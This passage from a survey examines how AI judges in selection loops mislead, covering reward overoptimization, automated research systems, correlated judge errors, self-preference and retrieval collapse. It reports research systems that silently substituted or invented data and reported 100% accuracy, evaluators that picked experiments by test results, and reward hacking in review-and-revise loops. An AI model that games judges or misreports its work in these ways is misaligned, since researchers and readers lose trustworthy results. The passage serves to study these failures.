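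To measure how strongly a proxy selects, they used the KL divergence, which expresses how far the selected answers differ as a group from what the writer produces without selection. For the best of $n$ answers it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 2.0 for the best of 20, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed the curve

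$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The gold score rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores.

They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, a proxy may learn to reward length itself. Choosing the best of a few ordinary answers does little damage, but much stronger selection picks out answers that are long and no better. Under their assumptions, pure noise would not produce such a decline.

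A research loop applies more selection than its number of drafts per round suggests. If a program keeps only the best of 20 drafts in each of five rounds, the divergences add up to at most about 10.2, roughly the same as picking the best of 60,000 answers once. The invented loop selects less strongly because it keeps four drafts until the last round. These numbers aren't enough to locate its peak, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the judge.

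The experiments used old, small models, and the gold standard was itself a model with its own errors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a newer version with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how the possible improvement depends on the number of comparisons $M$ used to train the proxy. Their answer, which they derived in theory and found to fit the experiments well, is roughly

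$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. When $K$ is larger than $\log M$, further selection has nothing reliable to work with and may do harm. More comparisons help, but slowly. Going from a thousand to a million doubles $\log M$ and raises the limit by about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues compare the whole process to picking from random draws with noisy feedback, as with Model D and its 20 drafts. In a research pipeline, further rounds with the same judge help less than some new outside information about which drafts are good. Gao and colleagues argue, under simplifying assumptions, that updating the proxy with new human judgments as the answers change would reduce the later decline. These updates would not remove the exaggeration that comes from noise.

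### Two automated research systems

Two well-known systems from 2025 use selection loops to produce machine-learning papers. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes one that starts from a person's research idea. It searches for relevant papers, plans an experiment in a dialogue between a "PhD" agent and a "Postdoc" agent, and prepares the data. A program called mle-solver then writes the experiment.

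Mle-solver keeps a pool of its highest-scoring programs. At each step it picks one at random and tries several modifications, either editing some lines or writing a new file. It runs each new program and tries up to three times to repair any that fail. A language model then scores the working programs from 0 to 1, using the plan, the code and the output, and the best modification replaces the weakest program in the pool. Another solver writes and revises the paper. *AgentRxiv* (2025), which builds on the system, confirms that language models score the work in both solvers.

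The system runs code, so it is not a closed loop, but the language model still decides what a good result is. Automated reviewers gave the finished papers an average score of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave them 3.8. The automated reviewers may be lenient in general, rather than selection causing the gap, but the gap is still a reason to be careful about using such scores to choose papers.

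*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also proposes its own ideas. It works in four stages: a first working version, tuning of the settings, the main experiments, and tests that remove parts of the method to see what each contributes. Within each stage, the system builds a tree of experiments. It runs each one, has a model check the charts, then repairs a failed experiment or extends a promising one. At the end of the stage, a language model picks the best experiment as the starting point for the next stage.

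The system also repeats the chosen experiments with different random seeds and reports the average and spread. This guards against luck in a single run, but it cannot detect a fault that every repetition shares.

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, and one received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance. They withdrew it after the review, as agreed with the organisers. Nobody edited the papers, but people chose 3 of about 40 generated ideas, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. The experiment therefore shows that the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper, which is all that Yamada and colleagues set out to test, but not how often it does so.

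Also, about 57% of the accepted paper's test data overlapped with its training data. Running the experiment again on the same data would have reproduced this problem every time without revealing it.

### Which experiments the systems choose

Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They train a model on the first, choose between versions with the second, called validation data, and use the third, the test data, once at the end. If test results influence the choice, the winning version's test score is subject to the winner's curse.

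Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 follow this rule. They invented a task so that the models could not have seen it in training. The system must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting a sequence of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". They kept each system's default models, except that they replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with OpenAI's o3-mini for writing code in The AI Scientist-v2.

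For each of 20 research projects, they took five candidate experiments whose training, validation and test results all gave the same ranking. They then made a second version by reversing only the test results, so that the best candidate by training and validation had the worst test result, and vice versa. Each system's own evaluator chose from each version ten times per project, for a total of 200 choices per version.

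| Rank by training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Only the test results had changed, so they must have caused the shift. The shift was much larger in The AI Scientist-v2, perhaps because its evaluator compares all five candidates at once, while Agent Laboratory's evaluator scores them one at a time. The systems also use different models, so the reason is uncertain.

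Reversed results are an extreme case. When all the results agree, an evaluator that looks at the test data picks much the same experiment as one that doesn't. How much the practice inflates published results depends on how noisy the test is. If five methods all have a true accuracy of 80% and each gets its own random test of 10,000 examples, the number used in this study, the best score will overstate the true accuracy by only about half a point. With 100 examples, it would overstate it by nearly 5 points. The inflation is therefore greatest where data are scarce, or where a system tries far more than five versions.

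The systems' design is partly at fault, because both show test results to the evaluator. A better model might ignore these results, but hiding them until the system has made its choice would be safer.

### Data and measures

Luo and colleagues also checked how the systems choose benchmarks, the standard data sets researchers use to compare methods. They offered the systems 20 versions of the task, randomly named and ordered, that ranged from easy to extremely hard, and asked them to choose four. They listed the best previous score for each version, which was higher for the easier versions.

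Agent Laboratory picked the first four benchmarks on the list in 82% of the 945 runs that made a choice, and in 80% when previous scores were not shown. The AI Scientist-v2 named specific benchmarks in 350 of its 1,000 research ideas. In those ideas, 47% of the choices were from the easiest group, compared with 18% when previous scores were not shown. Choosing easy benchmarks could make a method look better than it is. But the list paired easy tasks with high previous scores, so the system may have picked these tasks because they were well solved, not because they were easy. High previous scores are also harder to beat.

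To check for cheating with the test data, Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the labels at random. A method that learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70% on the test, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the answers. In 20 runs of each system, they found no sign that either had trained on the test data. For Agent Laboratory this is fairly weak evidence, since nine of its runs scored below 60% on a task where guessing gives 50%. Runs that weak would fall short of 70% or 80% even with some help from the test data.

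The suspicious scores had another cause. In five of the 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and three of these runs reported 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs, once to make the training faster. Neither of its papers mentioned the change, and The AI Scientist-v2's papers sometimes left it out too. Readers of a paper that left it out would have taken the results for scores on the original task.

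The last experiment tested whether the systems report whichever accuracy measure makes their results look better. The task had two equally valid measures, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to those with many colours. Luo and colleagues changed some test labels so that one measure came out lower than the other.

The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but the systems' choices of measure were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory used only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the prompt listed it first, including the ten where it gave the worse result. When the colour measure came first, it used both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it used only the shape measure, which gave the more flattering result each time, but three runs are too few to establish a pattern. The AI Scientist-v2 used neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and reported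 something else, such as the training loss (the error a model minimises while it learns).

These tests cover two systems from early 2025, and Luo and colleagues warn against applying the results to others. Newer models may follow a research plan more closely. Hu and Tang's experiments suggest that using a newer model doesn't by itself eliminate the winner's curse, but they involved instructions for a model rather than whole papers.

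### Auditing with the trace log

A finished paper contains little information about the experiments that were not selected. To measure how much this matters, Luo and colleagues used another model, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for four faults in the generated research. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. They gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with the trace log and the code.

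| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with log and code | False alarms, with log and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misused measure | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Choice based on test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than chance. When it also had the log and the code, it caught 78% of faults, up from 47%. For choices based on test results, the share it caught rose from 32% to 67%, which makes sense because only the log records what the system tried and dropped. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the log and the code for any paper by an automated system.

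A person can use the same records. Yamada and colleagues found the overlap between training and test data in their accepted paper by examining its code. The two workshop reviews they published don't mention the overlap.

The audit was easier than a real one in some ways. The two systems rarely or never committed some of the faults on their own, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand and changed the logs to match. A fault that nobody planted might be subtler or leave no trace in the log. The researchers also told the auditor which fault to look for. But the auditor was a small model by 2026 standards, and a stronger one could do better.

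False alarms are a bigger problem than the 74% suggests, because half of the test projects were faulty. Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 submitted papers have a certain fault. At the average rates, the auditor would flag 78 of those 100, along with 270 of the 900 sound papers. Only about 22% of the flagged papers would have the fault. An editor could use such an auditor to decide which logs a person should read first, but not to reject papers.

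## When the judge shares the writer's errors

Besides luck and taste, errors shared with the writer can lead a judge to overrate a draft. Without a reference answer, a model can check a factual claim only against what it learned in training, so it will tend to approve a false claim that it could have written itself.

A selection loop amplifies this tendency. Let $p_t$ be the share of drafts in round $t$ that contain a certain false claim. The judge keeps drafts with the claim at rate $a$ and drafts without it at rate $b$. If each new draft copies one of the seeds faithfully, every selection multiplies the odds of the claim by $a/b$, apart from chance:

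$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

Suppose 4 of the first 20 drafts in the invented pipeline contain the claim, and Model D would make the same mistake and is twice as likely to keep those drafts as the others. The claim's share then grows from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and, in the fifth round, 80%. The chance that the winning draft contains it is 89%. If D correctly classified the claim as false and were half as likely to keep those drafts, the chance would be less than 1%.

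### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On Helm, a public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

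Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People who don't know an answer would probably also choose the same wrong option more than a third of the time. Still, some pairs of models agreed strikingly often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly known connection, gave different wrong answers to only about one in 800 of the questions they both missed.

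More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in a model's accuracy raised its agreement with other models by about 5 percentage points, while a shared developer added only 2. On Hugging Face, a shared developer or basic design mattered more than accuracy. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of the link with accuracy, since accurate models would agree on correct answers that the keys mark as wrong.

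Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers in place of the key, which makes that model the judge. Another model then gets credit whenever it agrees with the judge, so

$$\text{judged accuracy} = P(\text{both right}) + g\,P(\text{both wrong}),$$

where $g$ is how often they choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In an invented example, the judge is right on 80% of questions, $g$ is 0.6, and the better of any two models gets everything right that the other does. A writer with a true accuracy of 60% then scores $0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 72\%$. A writer with a true accuracy of 90% scores $0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 86\%$. A real difference of 30 points appears as 14.

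The judges in the study overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger models. In a research loop, a writer model that is more accurate than the judge may therefore lose points for correct claims that the judge marks as wrong.

### Judges that favour similar models

Choosing a judge from another company does not guarantee that it makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similarly two models answer, whoever made them:

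$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions and calculated from the probability each model gives to each option. The term $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are equally accurate. The formula subtracts it because two good models often agree just because both are right. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them if they were unrelated. If they agree on 80%, $\kappa_p$ is 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum.

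Goel and colleagues compared 9 judges with 39 models on 8,707 hard questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. They calculated the similarity scores from the multiple-choice answers. The judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because a model that resembles a good judge is likely to be good too. But when Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

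The judges were open models from 2024, and similarity generally affected the smaller ones more, so better judges might be fairer. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so even a fair judge would share more of the writer's errors.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Several judges can average out their individual errors, but not the errors they share. Suppose that $n$ judges score a draft, that each score has an error $E_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average error is

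$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i E_i\Big) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big).$$

With $m$ independent judges, it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With an assumed correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ between their errors, five judges count as $5/3$, or about 1.7, independent judges. Adding more judges never raises this effective number above $1/\rho$, which here is 2. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of 5 points, averaging five independent judges would reduce it to 2.2 points, but averaging five judges with this correlation reduces it only to 3.9.

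The 60% agreement on Helm is not $\rho$ and does not belong in this formula. It covers only questions that both models got wrong, while $\rho$ also depends on how often they fail on the same questions. If two judges are each wrong on a share $e$ of all questions, then

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - e^2}{e(1-e)}.$$

When two judges each have an error rate of $e = 0.2$, their errors have a correlation of 0 if both are wrong on 4% of questions and 0.5 if both are wrong on 12%. In either case, they could choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong.

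Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the right quantity for nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. Three other tests gave similar results:

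| Task | Effective number of judges | Majority vote correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication or contradiction, first collection | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Implication or contradiction, second collection | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

A designer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell in advance which judge will be best, so using a panel can still be safer than guessing which single judge to use. But the panel's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In the first test, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

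In the three language tests, the correct answer was the one most of 100 people chose, and many items were ambiguous. Some shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable minority readings. Ambiguity cannot explain all of them, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on the first test's items where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation of their errors to 0.46.

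A panel can still be useful when its judges' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses models to check labels for online shops, reports an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge configurations. That makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still did better than any single judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, which favours adding another family over adding another prompt for the same one. In Kohli's test the gap was much smaller (about 0.44 and 0.39), and the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies. Designers would do better to measure the correlation on a sample with known answers than to infer it from which companies made the models.

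### Three models that check each other

Some designers go beyond voting and have models correct one another until the text stops changing. Shigemura (2025) claims stable results from such a system in *Recursive Knowledge Synthesis for Multi-LLM Systems*. One model writes, a second looks for logical inconsistencies, and a third audits the text for transparency and safety. A person manually passed each text from one model to the next, for up to 25 cycles. About 89% of 47 trials reached a stable state, after 12.3 cycles on average.

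The study did not measure factual accuracy. Its main score is

$$R = 0.3\,T + 0.4\,D + 0.3\,C,$$

where $T$ rates how openly the text explains its reasoning, $D$ is the share of planted inconsistencies that the auditor detected, and $C$ is the share of detected problems that the system fixed. One person assigned all the ratings, and the average was 0.78.

The planted problems included a direct contradiction, a misused technical term and a breach of an ethical rule. Finding them is useful, but a false figure that all three models accept might not contradict anything, and it would not change the score. Shigemura describes the work as a pilot study, and did not check the finished texts against known facts or compare the three-model system with a single model.

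It is also unclear how different the three models were. The paper names ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, but elsewhere describes separate ChatGPT sessions in all three roles. Even if the roles were split among ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, two of the models may have come from OpenAI, since Shigemura assumes that Copilot used a GPT-4-generation model.

The paper explains the stability with a theorem about *contraction mappings*. If one full cycle $V$ always brings two texts $x$ and $y$ closer together, so that

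$$\lVert V(x)-V(y)\rVert \le \gamma\,\lVert x-y\rVert \quad\text{with } 0 \le \gamma < 1,$$

then repeated cycles lead to the same text from any starting point. Shigemura gives the auditing step this property by definition and does not test it. If it did hold, a true first draft and a false one would end up as the same text. The theorem guarantees an attractor, but it doesn't make the attractor true.

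### Whether judges favour their own writing

A judge may also prefer text because it wrote the text. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng studied whether this *self-preference* relates to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. According to the summary in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), GPT-4 and Llama 2 could do this to some extent, and models that were better at it favoured their own text more.

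Self-preference is hard to measure because a model might rate its own text highest when that text really is the best, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes. Some studies therefore compare a judge's ratings with those of other judges. On one set of questions in *UDA* (2025), the bias ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three separate models as the standard and finds that writing style and later-stage training data both influence self-preference. However, models used as the standard can share the judge's errors.

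Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied preference for a model's family instead. Judges from four families compared pairs of answers, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own writing. The table gives the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, with a tie counted as half a win:

| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
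|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

The Qwen judge favours Qwen over the other families by 16 points, while the Yi judge doesn't favour Yi at all, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Comparing different judges of the same answers, as in the table, removes the effect of quality. Qwen and Yi then both gain 7.6 points from a judge of their own family. The average gain over all four families was 6.7 points, and it persisted when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for human judgments of quality on a subset of the answers.

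Familiar wording may explain much of this preference. On average, a judge gave each token of an answer from its own family about twice the probability it gave tokens from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the family effect shrank by 61%. If familiarity causes the preference, which they do not claim, a selection loop would tend to favour drafts its judge can easily predict, and this could put unusual ideas at a disadvantage.

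Answer order was an even bigger problem. In 55.4% of pairs, the judge chose a different winner when the answers swapped places. Awuni and colleagues counted these cases as ties, which cancels the effect of position but can also hide real preferences. A pipeline that compares drafts in pairs should at least run each comparison in both orders. These judges, too, were open models from 2024, so the 6.7-point figure may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

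### Revising a text to please a judge

When a writer revises a draft using a judge's comments, the judge's preferences shape the text as well as the choice between texts. The judge's score can then rise without a matching gain in quality. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and in 2024 Pan and colleagues raised it as a problem for repeated refinement.

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated several rounds of review and revision. They took 100 human-written papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference and had DeepSeek models write 100 more on the same topics. DeepSeek-R1, which had supplied the ideas for the generated papers, also reviewed both sets and accepted papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10. It accepted 78% of the generated papers and 49% of the human ones. The generated papers contained no real findings, because the system had predicted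 its experimental results instead of running the experiments.

People who compared 15 pairs of papers preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgments and the generated one in 33.3%. Li and colleagues chose the pairs with the largest score differences, where the reviewer was most likely to have overrated the generated paper. The comparison therefore shows that the reviewer can be badly wrong, but it probably exaggerates how wrong the reviewer usually is.

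After revision, the average score of the 22 rejected generated papers rose from 5.79 to 6.09, and that of 35 rejected human papers rose from 5.66 to 6.02. By the end of a second revision, the reviewer had accepted all the generated papers. Some of the first increase was probably regression to the mean, because papers rejected for low scores tend to score higher when they are scored again.

Some of the improvement was real, however. People checked 174 problems that the reviewer had raised in the generated papers and that rewording could fix, and found that the revisions had improved 81 of them (47%). The papers still passed without the missing experiments, which no revision could supply.

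In a simpler test that isolated the effect of style, Li and colleagues had a model polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph without changing the content. When 40% of the text was polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the threshold for acceptance. A writer in a loop could raise its scores the same way without learning anything about the subject.

About 5% of the human papers were still rejected after five revisions, although the conference's reviewers had given these papers middling scores and accepted one. Human papers also tended to score lower when their abstracts contained more words about bias, risks or limitations. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a loop may remove honest warnings because they lower the score. Rewriting already tends to remove hedges and minor objections, so selection would add to this effect.

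### Model reviewers and generated papers

Panels of model reviewers offer little protection against invented results. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng et al., 2025) found that a panel of three models accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers, and that reviewers often gave passing scores to papers whose integrity they had questioned.

It is less certain that models favour machine-written papers in particular. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which texts a model had helped to write. At one conference, reviewers who had used a model scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale than other reviewers did. They scored model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher, which looks like favouritism.

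Most of this difference disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. The increases were then 0.24 and 0.34 points, and the gap between them could be due to chance. Model-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and weak papers were more often model-assisted.

Leniency alone doesn't explain Li and colleagues' results. It can narrow the gap between a weak paper and a good one, but it would not normally put the weak one ahead. A preference for certain styles could, and the polishing test supports that explanation. Another important difference between the two studies is that a person was responsible for every real conference review and could correct the model's score.

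When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write reviews alone, it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. Such similar scores are worse for a selection loop than uniformly generous ones. Adding two points to every draft's score would not change which one wins, but when the scores are nearly equal, small differences in style or luck decide the result. When GPT-4o instead read the existing reviews of 230 papers and made the final decisions, it was stricter than the conference, accepting 19% of the papers compared with the conference's 47%.

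Model reviewers can also be useful. *AI for Auto-Research* describes a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The models did better than the top human reviewers on some dimensions but had recurring weaknesses. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites research in which 27% of reviewers at a machine-learning conference revised their assessments after receiving optional feedback from a model. These reviewers evidently found some of the feedback worth acting on, though their revisions don't prove it was correct.

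These results are easier to reconcile if a reviewer's comments and scores have different uses. A comment such as "the second table contradicts the abstract" gives a person something to check, which is valuable even if the same model then gives the paper a 7. A selection loop that keeps only the score discards the comment. A safer design would send serious objections to a person, or to a program that can test them, before the draft becomes a seed.

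## When generated text returns as a source

A judge that shares the writer's errors can still catch a false claim by looking it up, so designers often give their models a search tool or a library of papers. This helps only if the documents come from outside such pipelines. The finished notes that pipelines produce end up on websites, in company archives and in published papers, where a later search may find them with no sign that they were generated.

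Suppose the city in the insulation example files its faulty note in an archive. A year later, another department asks the same models whether to replace old boilers, and their search tool finds the note, which they can then cite as a source for advice to put off the replacement. The loop is still closed if the searches return only the models' earlier output, even though the pipeline looks open because it reads documents.

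### Models that retrieve their own articles

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a program searches for documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated what happens when those documents include articles the model wrote itself. Their employer, Graphite, has a prompt-tracking tool and so probably has a commercial interest in the subject, but they released their raw data and left out several settings that had made the effect stronger.

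The simulations used 1,019 questions. "Entity" questions ask for a comparison of named things, such as the best restaurants in a city, and "editorial" questions ask for general advice, such as how to improve a personal brand. Each simulation started with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for the question. The model answered ten times from those pages, then expanded an answer into an online article under instructions not to change the answer's content. The article became a source for the next round.

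The three simulations differed in how fast these articles displaced the original pages as sources. In Replace All, the articles replaced every original page after the first round. In Replace One, they replaced one page per round. In Search, they joined a pool that still held the originals, and a search program chose the ten most relevant excerpts each time.

Druck and Smith counted an entity question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. An editorial question had collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 Chat on 101 entity questions and 57 editorial ones:

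| Simulation | Entity questions collapsed, start / end | Editorial questions collapsed, start / end |
|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 3% / 88% | 30% / 91% |
| Replace One | 3% / 88% | 21% / 95% |
| Search | 2% / 77% | 32% / 75% |

In Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro's answers had collapsed by the end on 80% of entity questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's on 92%. Of all 1,528 simulations, about 8% had collapsed at the start and 80% by the end. Answers did not collapse in a control that added no model-written articles.

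When asked who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are, GPT-5.2 at first gave ten different answers. After five rounds of Replace One, all ten answers named the same people. One streamer had risen from half of the answers to all of them, while another who had appeared often was gone. Different names survived in each of nine separate runs, so the loop was preserving names that had entered the early articles by chance rather than moving toward one list the model favoured.

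This is a problem for anyone who repeats a question to check whether the answer is stable. Ten identical answers from a collapsed loop look like strong agreement, but a second run of the whole loop might produce ten identical copies of a different answer.

### Why one article has so much influence

Replace One had collapsed on 23% of entity questions when its sources included a single article by the model. At the same point, Replace All, whose sources were all by the model, had collapsed on 29%, so one article accounted for most of the collapse.

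In that round, the model cited its own articles at a rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for original pages that a detector classified as machine-written and 7.4% for those it classified as human-written. Machine authorship in general does not seem to explain the difference.

Quality partly explains why the model cites its own articles more often. GPT-5.2 rated them higher on most measures, especially on how directly they answered the question. But among sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model cited its own at a rate of 38.2% and the originals at 13.3%. After adjustment for all eight quality ratings, self-authorship added about 26 percentage points to the citation rate.

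Druck and Smith take this as a sign of self-preference, though they cannot tell whether the model responds to its own style or to its own conclusions. Another possible explanation is that the article combines the contents of all the original pages, since the model wrote it from an answer based on them. Quality ratings from 1 to 5 may not fully capture that advantage. Breaking documents into smaller excerpts reduced collapse, which suggests that having a complete answer in one place matters. A good test would add a similar article by a different model, but Druck and Smith left that for later work.

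The simulations also added no new human-written pages, and two of the three designs assumed that the search would find the model's articles. In the Search version, the program retrieved these articles more often than expected by chance. The experiments therefore show what can happen once a model's sources include its own work, but they do not establish that the live web is collapsing.

Retrieval requires no new training, so a note in a private archive can affect the answer to the next question anyone asks. On the web, a search engine must first list the page, which could take days. The semantic collapse in long conversations between models also happens without training, but it ends with the conversation, whereas a filed note stays in the archive.

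### One system citing another's encyclopedia

*What did Elon change?* (2025) reports that Elon Musk launched the encyclopedia Grokipedia on 27 October 2025. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) reports that his company's model, Grok, writes and revises the articles and assembles their citations. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit the text directly.

Tests by the *Guardian* then found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* says the answers were about the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company and the historian Richard Evans. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia content also appeared in answers from Anthropic's Claude.

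A citation to Grokipedia looks like outside support, but one model is citing text that another generated. This matters more because some of Grokipedia's own sources are unsound. *What did Elon change?* found that it used a smaller share of reliable sources than the English Wikipedia and a larger share of unreliable ones, including 34 citations to the conspiracy site InfoWars. The *Guardian*'s examples show that generated text can reach answers this way, but not how often it does. Also, GPT-5.2 didn't write Grokipedia, so the strong preference that Druck and Smith measured may not apply.

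Generated sources are common. The detector classified 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited for Druck and Smith's questions in January 2026 as wholly or partly machine-written. In June, the figure was 42.7%. Search tools could filter out such pages, but detectors make mistakes, and a single missed article may be enough to affect an answer. A detector would also let through an article that a person wrote after asking a chatbot what to include.

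Filtering is much easier inside a company, because the system's designers know which files the models wrote. They can label those files and exclude them from searches for evidence. In a pipeline of several models, they should do this for every model's output. Druck and Smith cite a 2025 simulation by Wang and colleagues in which different models that shared a database gradually became more alike.

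### Writing first and searching afterwards

Writers can also look for outside support for generated text after it is written. *Text First, Evidence Later?*, an opinion essay without data, describes a workflow in which researchers have a model draft an argument and then look for citations to fit it, whereas researchers traditionally search and weigh the literature first. The essay objects that someone with a finished paragraph looks for papers that agree with it and has little reason to look for ones that don't.

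A citation found by searching for support after a claim is written is weak evidence for the claim. Suppose a writer searches 20 papers, each with an independent 5% chance of seeming to support the claim if it is false and an 80% chance if it is true. The search has about a 64% chance of finding support for a false claim and will almost certainly find it for a true one, so success is only about 1.6 times as likely when the claim is true. If the writer had instead checked a single paper, chosen before anyone knew its result, support would be 16 times as likely when the claim is true. The citation looks the same in both cases because it doesn't show how many papers the writer passed over.

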